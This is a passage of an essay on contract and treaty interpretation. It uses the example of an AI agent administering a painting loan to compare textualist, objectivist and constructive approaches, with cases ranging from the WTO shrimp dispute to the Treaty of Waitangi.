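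Applied to the loan, the rule would allow the tour if the display clause came from the museum's standard form, and would count against the tour if the collector's solicitor wrote the clause. The rule would be of little or no help if both sides had worked through the wording together or had asked the agent to write it for them.

American courts also have a special rule for treaties between the United States and Native nations. They read these treaties as the Native signatories would have understood them, because the United States usually wrote them in English and its negotiators generally had far more power. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered treaties from the 1850s that secured the right of tribes in what is now Washington State to take fish "in common with" the settlers. The state argued that this gave tribal members only the same chance to fish as everyone else. The Court held that the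 tribes were entitled to a share of the catch, partly because of how they would have understood the promise.

This rule goes further than reading a term against its drafter. A court that applies it needs historical evidence to recover what the parties on one side actually understood, and it gives only that side's understanding priority, for reasons of fairness. The American negotiators may have wanted land for settlement while the tribes wanted to go on fishing, and the rule does not turn these aims into one purpose.

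### How broadly to describe the purpose

Even when nobody disputes the facts, people can describe the same purpose more or less broadly, which is known as the problem of the level of generality. A reasonable observer could say that the loan was for public display, for education, or for the mutual benefit of the collector and the museum. All of these are true, but they lead to different conclusions about the tour. If the purpose was display, the tour serves it, because people in other cities are members of the public too. If it was education, the museum's pupils lose their painting for half a year, though one could reply that the tour would educate more people elsewhere. If it was mutual benefit, perhaps the tour may go ahead as long as the collector lends the museum another picture in the meantime.

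The parties in *Joyner* had the same trouble. Both intended the condition to get all the land developed by the deadline, but they disagreed about whether a lot with sewers and no building was developed. Appeals to commercial sense are no more precise because, as Edelman notes, what makes commercial sense to one party may often be nonsense to the other.

Treaty lawyers face the same problem with many more parties. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The use of the singular in that phrase suggests that each treaty has a single object and purpose.

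A dispute about shrimp tested this view. The United States had banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles, except from countries it had certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). World trade rules allow countries to restrict trade to conserve exhaustible natural resources, but not in a way that amounts to unjustifiable discrimination. The panel that first heard the case relied on the purpose of the trade agreements as a whole and concluded that this exception could not cover measures that would undermine the multilateral trading system.

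On appeal, the United States replied that most treaties have "no single, undiluted object and purpose" but several, which may conflict. It pointed out that the preamble to the WTO Agreement calls for more trade and, in the same clause, for protecting the environment, which is a fair description of the preamble. Readers could easily mistake the remark about treaties for a ruling because it appears in the appeal report in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 1998* (2000), but it comes from a summary of the American argument and has only the authority of one party's case.

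The WTO Appellate Body held that interpreters must begin with the words of the particular provision and look for the purpose there first. They may turn to the purpose of the whole treaty if the text is inconclusive, or to confirm their reading. It found that the panel had described the purpose too broadly. The relevant clause was meant to stop countries from abusing the exceptions, and although the agreement presupposes a functioning trading system, that was not a test for judging a particular measure. The Appellate Body therefore rejected the panel's reasoning, but it still ruled against the United States because of how the country had applied the ban.

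Starting with the provision narrows the choice but doesn't remove it. When the Appellate Body had to decide whether turtles were an "exhaustible natural resource", it drew on the preamble's commitment to sustainable development, so it still relied on the purposes of the whole agreement. Likewise, the agent could ask what the display clause is for, instead of what the loan is for. The collector will say the clause is there to keep the painting out of storage, which a tour would do, while the museum will say it is there to let visitors to the museum see the painting. Both descriptions fit the words and are about equally specific.

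### What an objectivist can say in reply

An objectivist can answer that the reasonable observer needs more than a true description of the purpose. Nearly every contract is for mutual benefit, so that description doesn't distinguish this one. The observer has to choose among the others using what both parties could see when they signed. If they had approved an insurance policy that covered the painting only inside the museum's building, a reasonable person would infer that they meant it to stay there. A reasonable person would infer that they meant it to travel if the museum had accepted a clause about who pays for transport between venues. The right level of generality may then be a question of evidence, which more documents could settle.

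The objectivist can also answer the charge of inventing intent, because the claim is only that a reasonable person would have taken the museum to be agreeing to the tour, not that the museum wanted it, which would be an invention. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the burden of proof and the rule against the drafter at least apply to everyone, and people who know about them in advance have a reason to write more clearly. Relying on private intentions has neither advantage, since a party could always describe its own afterwards in whatever way suited it.

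I think this defence succeeds for cases like the barrel of oil, where the outward evidence supports one reading and a party who thought otherwise should have known better. It is weaker where reasonable people would disagree. UNIDROIT's test refers to reasonable persons of the same kind as the parties, which is easy to apply to two oil traders, but a collector and a museum are not of the same kind. A reasonable collector might expect some say in where the painting hangs, and a reasonable museum director might expect a five-year loan to remain in place for five years. Edelman's observer stands in the position of both parties and can combine what they knew, but would still have no basis in that knowledge for preferring one party's expectations. The same would be true of a language model used as the observer. If both readings are reasonable given the contract and the letters, the objective approach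 can still decide between the parties through its rules about proof and drafting, but it has not found a single purpose.

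## The view that the parties agreed only on the words

If reasonable people could find either purpose in the loan, perhaps the agent should stop looking for one. On this view, the collector and the museum agreed on a sentence about public display, and any purpose behind it belongs to one of them or to nobody. Textualists make the same claim about statutes. In *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, Goldsworthy (2021) quotes Scalia and Garner as writing that a majority of legislators agree on the final language of a law and that this "is all they have agreed on."

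This can sound pedantic, but it protects people who have had to compromise.

### What a compromise gives each side

Suppose the collector and the museum had discussed touring before they signed. The collector wanted the painting to travel for ten weeks a year, and the museum wanted it to stay put. After a month of bargaining they wrote down four weeks. The collector now asks for a fifth because it would make the painting better known. A tenth week would do that too, and the museum refused to sign for ten. The museum might reply that the agent should read the four weeks narrowly, since local schools lose their visits each week the painting is away, but they lose them in the first week too, and the museum agreed to that week.

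Neither purpose explains why the parties settled on four weeks. They chose four because that was how far each side was willing to compromise, and an agent that extends the period to serve fame gives the collector something it asked for and didn't get. A purpose both sides could accept, such as balancing fame against teaching, fits three or five weeks just as well.

Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, has long argued along these lines. Lawyers widely regard his article *Statutes' Domains* (1983) as a foundation of textualism, according to *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives*. Easterbrook (1991) later wrote that a realistic understanding of statutes "treats them as compromises". He has also described a Supreme Court case in which the winner of a lawsuit wanted the loser to pay for its expert witnesses. The winner was confident that Congress would have included such fees if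 it had considered the question. As Easterbrook tells it, the Justices thought it illegitimate to ask what Congress would have done, though they didn't think the winner had misjudged Congress.

Compromise also makes purposes hard to discover. A legislator who wants a strong law may vote for a weak one because nothing better can pass, and may even praise it in public. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency* (2024), cite Manning among the scholars who have raised the problem that compromises and strategic votes hide what legislators want. In a contract, the parties' letters can mislead even if they are sincere. The collector's letters about fame are evidence of what the collector wanted, which may be more than the museum conceded.

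The argument works only if the parties bargained over the disputed point. If nobody thought of touring, neither side tried and failed to secure it, so an agent that allowed a tour would not be undoing a concession. The agent would still be adding to the agreement, but a textualist would need a different reason to object.

### Why a firm might want the narrower reading

Economists of contract law offer such a reason. Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, argue that business firms commonly prefer courts to stay as close as possible to the ordinary meanings of words. Schwartz and Scott (2010), in *Contract Interpretation Redux*, call literalism impossible and reject the common view that they want a judge only to look up the disputed word in a dictionary. Their judge reads the whole contract and hears what the parties did or failed to do. Unless the parties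 ask for more, the judge ignores their negotiations, their earlier contracts, the customs of their trade and even their usual practice under the contract in dispute.

They concede that a judge who saw all this evidence would be more likely to get the answer right, but argue that the improvement often costs more than it is worth. Suppose a builder has put up a building, and the parties agree on how many rooms it has but dispute whether it is S*, the building the contract required. If the court wrongly accepts a worse building, S−, the buyer pays the full price and loses the difference in value, v(S*) − v(S−). If the court wrongly decides that the contract called for a better one, S+, the builder loses v(S+) − v(S*), which the buyer can deduct from the price.

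Schwartz and Scott assume that the parties have written their contract clearly enough for the court to be right more often than wrong, and that its mistakes favour buyers as often as builders. More evidence would make the mistakes smaller without changing the average result. Suppose a mistake would either gain or lose the buyer £20,000, and a full hearing would prevent it but add £30,000 to the buyer's legal bill. Before any dispute arises, the gain and the loss are equally likely. A buyer that cares only about its average profit won't pay £30,000 to remove that risk.

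They also point out that parties can share an intention about how others should interpret their contract. Many contracts contain a merger clause, under which the document replaces everything the parties said before. If the loan contained one, an agent that searched old emails for the spirit of the deal might be ignoring something both sides wanted. In that case, a narrow reading would respect their shared intention.

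Many American courts read contracts this way. A survey by Scott counted thirty-eight states as textualist and nine as contextualist, meaning that courts in those nine admit a wide range of background evidence. Schwartz and Sepe (2024) explain that textualist courts believe giving most weight to the contract itself best preserves the parties' deal and makes the outcome more predictable. Academics are less keen on textualism. Ben-Shahar joked on Jotwell in 2023 that they find plain meaning an unintelligent concept, with nothing to theorise about. But what courts do doesn't show which approach the parties want, and Benoliel (2017), in *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts*, describes what most contracting parties prefer as the central question that still divides textualists and contextualists.

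Schwartz and Scott limit their theory to contracts between firms, such as companies with at least five employees. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2014), in *Text and Context*, observe that modern textualists have in mind tailor-made contracts between legally sophisticated parties. The collector may be one person with one famous painting. If the agent gets the clause wrong, there may be no later loans to average out the mistake. Schwartz and Scott accept that even a firm may want a full hearing when a correct reading is unusually important.

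A software agent can also read several years of emails in minutes, which removes part of the expense that justified leaving them out. The parties would still have to argue about what the emails meant, and a party that regretted the deal could still claim that a clear word had some private meaning.

### Flexible until the relationship ends

Lisa Bernstein's research on grain traders supports strict reading for a reason that has little to do with cost. *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) studies the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has run arbitrations since 1896. Members must arbitrate their disputes with one another there, and the association can expel a member who ignores a ruling. The arbitrators come from the industry, so they know its customs far better than an ordinary judge.

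Bernstein found that, despite that knowledge, the grain arbitrators did not let trade customs or the parties' past conduct vary the written contract or the association's trade rules. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American law on sales of goods, courts must consider such customs and conduct, and they often let these override the document.

She explains this by distinguishing two sets of norms. Traders follow relationship-preserving norms while they perform their contracts and settle differences between themselves. End-game norms are those they would want an outsider to apply when the relationship has broken down. A buyer might accept grain on Wednesday that was due on Monday, because he expects to need a similar favour next month. He hasn't agreed that "Monday" in the contract means Wednesday, and if the seller later cheats him, he may want the arbitrators to enforce the Monday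 deadline.

In her later work on the cotton trade, Bernstein quotes mills that described this sequence. One advised traders to "try an amicable settlement; go to arbitration when all else fails". She also found that a significant percentage of the disputes that reached the cotton industry's appeal board seemed to be between parties who did not intend to deal with each other again.

The rulings are good evidence of how the arbitrators decided cases. Concluding from them that traders in general want strict terms at the end requires a further inference, which may not hold outside such trades. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code reply that Bernstein has at most identified some conditions under which it works badly. Grain traders deal repeatedly under detailed standard rules, whereas the collector and the museum have one loan and one short clause about display.

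Still, her distinction matters for how the agent should treat cooperative conduct, such as the museum letting the painting go to a neighbouring town for several weekends. The Restatement would count that as evidence for the collector's reading. Bernstein's work suggests that the museum may instead have thought it could refuse but wanted to stay on good terms. The weekends alone fit both explanations. If the museum had written "happy to help this once", that would point to a favour. "Of course, the contract allows it" would point to a shared reading of the clause.

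If the agent treated every favour as a concession about what the clause means, the museum would have a reason to stop granting favours. Bernstein criticises the Code on this ground, because she thinks it makes traders less willing to be flexible. The agent could avoid the problem by asking, whenever the museum grants a favour, whether it is interpreting the clause or waiving it.

Her findings don't show that such relationships have no spirit. The traders' give and take looks much like the social contract that Lax and Sebenius describe, but the traders may not want a third party to enforce it. The loan also has more than three years to run when the collector asks for the tour. An agent that cited end-game norms at that point could help end the relationship.

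### Many minds, one mind and no mind

The arguments so far are reasons not to use a purpose even if one exists. Scalia and Garner go further and call the collective intent of a legislature "pure fiction". Pojanowski, in a 2025 review on Jotwell, sorts the arguments for such scepticism into three problems.

The "many minds" problem is that the members of a group have different intentions, which may be impossible to combine into one. The "one mind" problem is that people who speak of the group's own intention seem to posit an extra mind beyond those of its members. The "no mind" problem is that probably nobody in the group considered the question. In the loan, the collector and the museum wanted different things, they had no joint mind separate from their own, and perhaps nobody thought about touring.

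The discussion so far has treated the museum as a single mind, but museums are groups too. Suppose three trustees, Ada, Ben and Cora, run this one, and the agent asks them how the museum understands the loan. They vote on three statements. All three think that touring is within the spirit of the agreement if and only if display anywhere counts and touring is safe.

| Trustee | Display anywhere counts | Touring is safe | Touring is therefore within the spirit |
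|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent. Ben accepts that the clause covers other cities but fears that travel would damage the canvas, while Cora trusts the packers but thinks the clause refers only to this museum. Yet the board accepts each premise by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion by the same margin. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

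The museum favours the tour if the agent asks the board only about the two premises and draws the conclusion itself, but opposes it if the agent asks only about the tour. The trustees hold the same opinions in both cases, so the museum's supposed view depends on which questions the board is asked. Even one party to an agreement may therefore lack a single purpose, at least if we infer its purpose by counting its members' opinions.

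Majority preferences can also form a cycle. On another board, one trustee ranks keeping the painting where it is first, a short tour second and a long tour third. A second trustee ranks the short tour first, the long tour second and staying third. The third thinks only a long tour would justify packing the painting, and so ranks the long tour first, staying second and the short tour third. Two of the three then prefer staying to a short tour, two prefer a short tour to a long one, and two prefer a long tour to staying.

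### How legislatures might have intentions after all

Goldsworthy replies that the sceptics need intentions to interpret a law. Scalia and Garner let judges correct obvious drafting errors and use a law's purpose to choose between meanings the words allow. But wording is a drafting error only if the writer meant something else. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) gives another example. An American statute requires the President to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks that declaration meets the condition for every later conflict, because readers understand what Congress was trying to do.

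Similarly, the museum couldn't satisfy the loan's display clause by hanging the painting in a public gallery with its face to the wall, although the clause doesn't specify which way it should face. If the parties had agreed only on a string of words, the agent would have no way to know this. So the textualist needs a more modest claim, that purpose helps to show what the words mean but can't add to or contradict them.

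That leaves the question of whose purpose it is. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* reviews a book by Richard Ekins, whose answer builds on Bratman's account of shared plans. Members of a legislature disagree about particular bills, but they share a standing plan to consider proposals and treat the winning side of a vote as the legislature's decision. Someone who votes against a bill still intends the vote to be binding. On this theory, the legislature's intention is the proposal before it, not the sum of what its members privately hoped for.

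Ekins applies this to an old hypothetical law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. It doesn't cover a tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a train. He thinks judges can say so without any power to repair the law, because the legislature took for granted the common-law rule that crimes require a voluntary act and a guilty mind. But he doesn't allow judges to fill a gap merely because the legislature didn't consider a case, since the legislature changed only what it intended to change.

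If the trustees approved the loan based on a memo about school visits, then under Ekins's theory the agent could treat that memo as evidence of what the museum decided, even if Ada had privately hoped for a tour. Collins and Tan object that Ekins defines the content of a proposal by what a reasonable sole legislator would be likely to intend, and they doubt that this imagined person has much to do with the real legislature. The definition also relies again on a reasonable observer, so it has the same problem that two reasonable readings may remain.

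They suggest that an institution can have a point of view that comes from its procedures and its other commitments. A university would hold a political opinion if its procedures had ratified it, but not just because everyone who works there holds it. On this view, the museum's agent would consult the museum's charter, minutes and policy on borrowed works rather than take a new poll of the trustees.

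Doerfler agrees that a group can have intentions its members don't all share. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its people have never heard of, because they have delegated legal strategy to a general counsel who intends to settle. He thinks Congress lacks such intentions because its members have not agreed to treat anyone's view of a bill, such as its sponsor's, as authoritative. He recommends that readers pretend a statute has a single author and ask what that author would have meant by it. This is close to what Manning calls objectified intent, the meaning a reasonable person would attach to the words.

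On Doerfler's account, the split among the trustees may not matter. If they had authorised the museum's director to negotiate loans, the director's understanding could count as the museum's, whatever Ben and Cora thought. If they had kept the decision for themselves and never discussed what the clause meant, the museum might have no understanding of it.

Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, defends the simpler idea that a legislature intends what enough of its members intend. After an Australian court read a migration law narrowly, the responsible minister introduced an amendment and explained that it would apply the law's own fairness rules to all visa applications. Tan argues that because a majority voted for the amendment, the minister's explanation can show what parliament intended. Not every member needs to have studied the bill, because many defer to their party's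 experts. Tan claims only that such intentions sometimes exist.

He also argues that the voting paradoxes prove too much, since they also affect elections and courts with several judges, and few people conclude that no one ever wins an election. Circles do not arise if the members' preferences fit on a single scale, because the middle member's choice then wins. If the third trustee on the second board preferred a short tour to none, the short tour would beat both alternatives. But Ada, Ben and Cora would still need a rule about which vote counts, because their majorities conflict over connected statements, not over a ranking.

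### From parliaments to two parties

The "many minds" problem applies differently to the loan than to a parliament. The collector and the museum both had to consent to the agreement, so neither was outvoted. Two parties can also talk to each other in a way that hundreds of legislators can't, so they may well have shared an understanding of the clause. The claim that they agreed only on the words needs evidence, and the sceptics' arguments about large assemblies don't provide it.

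Doerfler's point about delegation applies more directly. The collector and the museum are separate parties, and neither has authority to say what both of them meant. They have jointly appointed an agent to administer the loan, but this doesn't make the agent's reading of the agreement theirs. If they gave it that authority in the contract, its decision would bind them because they had chosen the procedure, much as a vote binds the members who voted against the result. The "no mind" problem applies unchanged, because two people can overlook a question as easily as two hundred can.

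The compromise argument may be even stronger for a contract than for a statute. A legislator in the minority may get nothing, but either party to a loan can refuse to sign, so each chose the concessions it made. The museum could have refused to allow four weeks of touring. If the agent then allows a fifth, it removes the limit that made the museum willing to sign.

### When the words are what the parties dispute

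The actual contract, however, contains no four-week limit, only the requirement that the painting "shall be kept on public display". Suppose this wording was also a compromise. The collector had proposed "on public display in several cities" and the museum "on public display in the museum". Neither would sign the other's version, so they took out the places and signed what was left. Negotiators often settle on such wording, sometimes deliberately, because each side can accept it without giving up its position.

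Under the compromise argument, the agent then can't interpret the clause by either side's purpose, but the words alone don't answer the question. Words can record how far each side agreed to go only if both sides can tell how far that is. A number of weeks does this well, so people seldom need help applying one. They are more likely to ask for help with a phrase like "public display", where the textualist can help least.

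A textualist could accept this and say that the clause doesn't cover touring. Easterbrook's 1983 article opens with the question of when a court should interpret a law and when it should hold that the law doesn't apply. But if the agent holds that the clause doesn't apply, the result depends on a default rule, as it did under the common-ground reading. If the default keeps the painting where it is, the museum gets the restriction it tried and failed to write into the contract. Otherwise, the collector gets the tour it failed to secure.

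## The view that the interpreter has to construct the purpose

When the text doesn't settle a question and neither side gave up its purpose for the other's, the agent still affects the outcome if it reports only that the agreement is silent. The galleries on the proposed tour need an answer, and without one the painting stays where it is, as the museum wants. Charny (1991) makes this point about courts in *Hypothetical Bargains*. A court that refuses to supply a missing term still applies a rule, which is that the parties have only the rights they wrote down. Better drafting can't remove the need for such rules, he argues, because any instructions in a contract about how to read it would need interpreting too, and so would the instructions for reading those.

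As with the earlier views, a rule that the parties didn't choose will settle the dispute over the tour, whatever the agent does. People who think the interpreter has to construct the purpose conclude that the agent should choose this rule for good reasons and explain them to the collector and the museum. Stone observes in *Democratic Defaults* that theories which base contracts on the parties' free assent give little guidance on how to fill gaps, so courts have to appeal to other values.

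### Fitting the record and showing it in its best light

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known theory of this kind in *Law's Empire* (1986). In what he calls constructive interpretation, the interpreter proposes a purpose for a text or practice that makes it the best example it can be of its kind. The purpose has to fit the text or practice well enough to count as an interpretation of it. If several purposes fit, the interpreter should prefer the one that gives the text or practice the most attractive justification.

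Dworkin compares judges to novelists who take turns writing one chapter each of a book. The novelist writing chapter six can't reveal that the detective is a ghost if the first five chapters have shown her eating breakfast and paying rent. But those chapters may fit both a story about revenge and a story about forgiveness, and the novelist should then continue with whichever story makes the better novel.

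One of his legal examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and seemed likely to change his mind. The state's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court still refused him the inheritance, partly on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Letting Elmer inherit fits the words of the statute, but excluding him fits the rest of the law better and makes the law of wills easier to defend.

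In the case of the loan, the first test leaves the agent with the purposes that fit the evidence, and the second chooses among them. Suppose the file shows that the collector gave local teachers a private viewing, and that the museum paid for a catalogue that shops sold nationwide. Neither fame nor local teaching alone explains both facts, but two broader purposes might. The parties may have meant to help each other use the painting, as long as neither spoiled the other's plans. Or they may have meant the museum to control the painting for five years in return for publicising it. The first purpose would allow a tour if the museum had plenty of notice and a substitute picture for its pupils, while the second would leave the decision to the museum. An agent that cares most about cooperation will prefer the first purpose, and one that cares most about certainty will prefer the second.

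Dworkin accepts that interpreters' own convictions affect their conclusions, but thinks there is usually still a best answer. Even if he is right, two agents with the same file could sincerely reach different answers. That is a practical worry for the collector and the museum, who hired the agent to administer a loan, not for its moral outlook.

### What the parties would have agreed on

Lawyers more often ask what the parties would have agreed on if they had considered the question. This hypothetical bargain test seems to stay closer to the parties than Dworkin's test because it starts from what they wanted. Charny gives the example of a car rental contract whose insurance covered the customer and a list of other drivers, such as family members and business partners. If a restaurant valet has an accident in the car, a judge who finds the list unclear can ask whether the company and the customer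 would have agreed to include valets.

Charny points out that interpreters can ask this question about these particular parties or about parties of this type in general. They can also imagine the parties with the knowledge and judgement they really had, or as perfectly rational and well informed. The two choices are independent, so the test has four versions. For the loan, the agent could ask what this collector and this director would probably have agreed to, or what lenders and museums usually agree to. It could also ask what either pair would have agreed to had they known how many people would come to see the painting in other cities. These questions may have different answers, and Charny thinks some distinguished judges have used the test to reach incorrect and perhaps incoherent results.

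Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), add that the term most parties would have wanted is sometimes the wrong one to supply. Supplying that term saves everyone trouble when the parties left a gap because the term would have cost more to write than it was worth. But sometimes a gap exists because one party knew about a problem and kept quiet to protect its bargaining position. Ayres and Gertner then propose a penalty default, a term the better-informed party would dislike, to give that party a reason to speak up.

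Ayres and Gertner explain the rule in the English case of *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) as a penalty default. A carrier was late in transporting a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle. Under the rule, a carrier doesn't have to pay for unusual losses it had no reason to expect, so a customer with a lot at stake has a reason to mention it beforehand. Similarly, if the collector was already planning a tour on signing day and said nothing in case the museum asked for a fee, a penalty default would rule out the tour, even if the two would have agreed on one after an open discussion. Ayres and Gertner's rule is therefore also a construction, but it aims to improve future agreements rather than reproduce the one these parties would have made.

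### Three rules and three answers

Even if the agent knew exactly how much each party valued every outcome, it would still have to decide how to combine their interests. The invented figures below show each party's gain, in thousands of pounds, compared with having no loan.

| Term | Collector's gain | Museum's gain | Total | Product | Gain of the worse-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painting stays | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 | **17.5** | 2.5 |
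| The painting tours freely | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| The parties split the year | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

An agent whose rule is to maximize the total gain allows the free tour, which is worth 11 to the two parties together. The usual argument for this rule is that rational parties would want their deal to create as much value as possible, since they could then share the extra value.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule as a solution to the bargaining problem. It multiplies the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement, and selects the outcome with the largest product. Under this rule the painting stays, because touring would quadruple the collector's gain but divide the museum's by seven, which lowers the product. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never selects an outcome if another would be better for both parties,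 and it treats parties in identical positions alike. Its result doesn't depend on the units in which the agent measures each party's gains, or on whether options the parties would have rejected were available.

His theory also allows lotteries between outcomes. A five-in-twelve chance of a free tour, and otherwise no tour, would give the collector an expected gain of 5.625 and the museum one of 4.5. The product of these gains is about 25.3, which is higher than for any of the three definite terms. The answer that the painting stays therefore holds only if the agent limits itself to the terms in the table, though few people would expect to find a lottery in the spirit of their contract.

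If the agent instead chooses the option that gives the worse-off party the most, it splits the year. The worse-off party then gains 4, compared with 2.5 if the painting stays and 1 if it tours. John Rawls made a similar rule famous, though he proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, not private contracts. The rule might appeal to parties who fear a bad outcome more than they hope for a good one.

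The figures are the same throughout, so the results differ only because the rules do. The total also depends on treating a pound as equally important to both sides. If the agent thinks that a pound matters twice as much to a small museum as to a wealthy collector, it should double the museum's figures. Staying then has the largest total, 16.5, and the other two terms have 12 each. Staying is still best under the product rule, and the split is still best under the rule for the worse-off party. An agent that reported any of these results as "what the parties would have agreed on" would be leaving out a choice it had made itself.

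### Who gets the gain

Economists have a reason for preferring the largest total. If the parties can pay each other, the collector can buy the museum's consent. The free tour is worth 7.5 more to the collector than having the painting stay, and 6 less to the museum, so any payment between 6 and 7.5 leaves both better off. Some payment would likewise make both prefer the tour to any other term with a smaller total, so parties who can bargain easily should agree on the tour, however they divide the gain.

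But this doesn't determine the payment. Every extra pound for the museum is a pound less for the collector, and the total remains 11. Ben-Shahar (2009) argues in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that lawyers who fill gaps by maximising the parties' joint gain overlook this. Their theory assumes that the parties adjust the price to compensate whoever a term disadvantages, so a court can't also use it to set a missing price. He writes that on such questions "there is no joint will", because each side wants a larger share.

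His example is *Oglebay Norton v. Armco*, a dispute between two large companies over the price of shipping iron ore after their pricing formula had stopped working. The court found that any price from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton was reasonable, and ordered the companies' chief executives to meet and mediate the future price.

Ben-Shahar proposes that courts should copy the bargain the parties would probably have struck given their relative bargaining strength. If six museums wanted the painting, the collector would pay close to 6 for the tour. If only this museum had a secure enough gallery, the payment would be close to 7.5. He admits that favouring the stronger party sounds unfair, but replies that strong parties would usually contract out of a more generous rule. His approach may predict the parties' bargain well, but it is less obviously an account of the bargain's spirit, since the museum's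 weakness was not one of the purposes of the loan.

Even an agent that wanted to divide the gain equally would need to know what the parties are entitled to if they fail to agree. If the alternative is no loan, each party gains 5.5 and the collector pays 4.5. If the alternative is that the painting stays, the tour adds 1.5, so each party gets 0.75 and the collector pays 6.75. If the collector is already entitled to tour, the payment is zero. So the agent can't calculate the payment without first deciding whether the contract allows the tour, which is the question the hypothetical bargain was supposed to answer.

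The agent also has to supply all the terms of the bargain. Suppose it allows the tour because the parties would have agreed to one for a fee. If it doesn't also make the collector pay that fee, the museum gains only 1, under a deal it would have turned down.

### The principles of the Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealand's institutions have been constructing the purpose of the Treaty of Waitangi for half a century. Representatives of the British Crown and more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the treaty in 1840, and it has an English and a Māori text. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty to the Queen and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they gave her *kāwanatanga*, a word missionaries had formed from "governor". They kept *tino rangatiratanga*, roughly full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasured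 things.

A reader of the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi would conclude that the chiefs had given up the highest authority in New Zealand, but someone who knew only the Māori text could well conclude that they had kept it and allowed the Queen to set up a government. The parties seem to have understood the agreement differently. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry into Māori claims, found that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

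A court could have given priority to the Māori understanding, as American courts do for treaties with Native nations. New Zealand's Parliament instead passed the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975, which set up the Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had acted inconsistently with "the principles of the Treaty". The Act included both texts and authorised the Tribunal to decide the issues raised by the differences between them. It did not list the principles, so someone else had to work them out.

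The Court of Appeal did much of this work in 1987. The government was about to transfer large areas of public land to new state-owned companies, which could have sold it before the Tribunal heard Māori claims to it. The New Zealand Māori Council sued, relying on a section of the State-Owned Enterprises Act that barred the Crown from acting inconsistently with the principles of the Treaty. The judges ruled for the Council and described the relationship between the Crown and Māori as something like a partnership, in which each side must treat the other reasonably and with the utmost good faith. Sir Robin Cooke, the court's president, wrote that the spirit of the Treaty mattered for the case rather than the differences between its texts.

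Partnership has clear strengths as a constructive interpretation. Both texts give the Crown some power to govern and protect something that belonged to the chiefs, and a duty of good faith helps both sides live with that arrangement. It also let the judges reach a sensible answer about the land without deciding who had held sovereignty in 1840. Partnership fits the texts less well on sovereignty, where they differ most, because the court assumed that the Crown's Parliament was supreme.

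Some Māori critics object that the Treaty principles replace the text the chiefs signed with a milder version, in which *tino rangatiratanga* becomes a right to consultation and good faith. The ACT Party, a small party in the governing coalition, complained that judges, the Tribunal and officials had created principles that Parliament had never defined, and that these gave people different rights according to their ancestry. Its Treaty Principles Bill would have replaced them with three: the government has full power to govern; the Crown respects the rights that Māori groups had in 1840, but upholds any that differ from everyone else's only if a Treaty settlement provides for them; and everyone is equal before the law. Parliament rejected the bill in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

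Both groups can say that the principles contain things the signatories never agreed to. But ACT's three principles were also constructed, and opponents could use Dworkin's first test against them, because they left little room for the authority that the Māori text promised the chiefs. Another problem is that Parliament belongs to one side of the Treaty, so if it defines the principles alone, one party decides what the agreement was for. The same is true of the courts, to a lesser extent.

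After the vote, the dispute shifted to how much weight the principles should have. Some laws require officials to "give effect to" them, while others use weaker phrases. The coalition agreement between the National and New Zealand First parties had promised to review these references and either replace them with specific words or repeal them. The Conversation's *Will weakening Treaty provisions in NZ law create more problems* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Cabinet agreed to advance a single low standard, under which officials need only "take into account" the principles. The ministerial advisory group had suggested more consistent wording but not this upper limit.

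RNZ's *‘As damaging as the Treaty Principles Bill’* (2026) describes a draft bill that would remove references to the principles from five Acts and make them more specific in two others. Paul Goldsmith, the justice minister, says the aim is greater certainty. Luke Fitzmaurice-Brown, a law lecturer, told RNZ that limiting the clauses could damage the Treaty's legal weight as much as ACT's bill would have done. Tukaki's *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms* (2026) reports that in July the Tribunal recommended that the Crown pause the programme immediately. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that November's general election left the coalition dependent on the centrist Opportunity Party. Labour's leader has said the changes will not progress if he governs, so their future was uncertain at the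 end of November.

An agent that decides the loan was meant to help both parties use the painting would also have to decide whether this purpose settles the dispute or is only one thing to weigh, alongside the cost of a tour and the risk to the canvas.

### The charge of invented intent

Neither text of the Treaty mentions a partnership. Anyone who claims without evidence that the chiefs and the Crown intended one in 1840 has invented an intent. The agent risks doing the same whenever it constructs a purpose for the loan and then attributes it to the collector and the museum.

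In *More Contract Lore*, Hillman (2020) counts talk of what the parties intended where their contract has a gap as "contract lore", a traditional belief that lawyers repeat with confidence although it is a myth. Arbel and Hoffman cite him in *Generative Gap Filling* for the suggestion that there may be no fact about what the parties intended in a gap.

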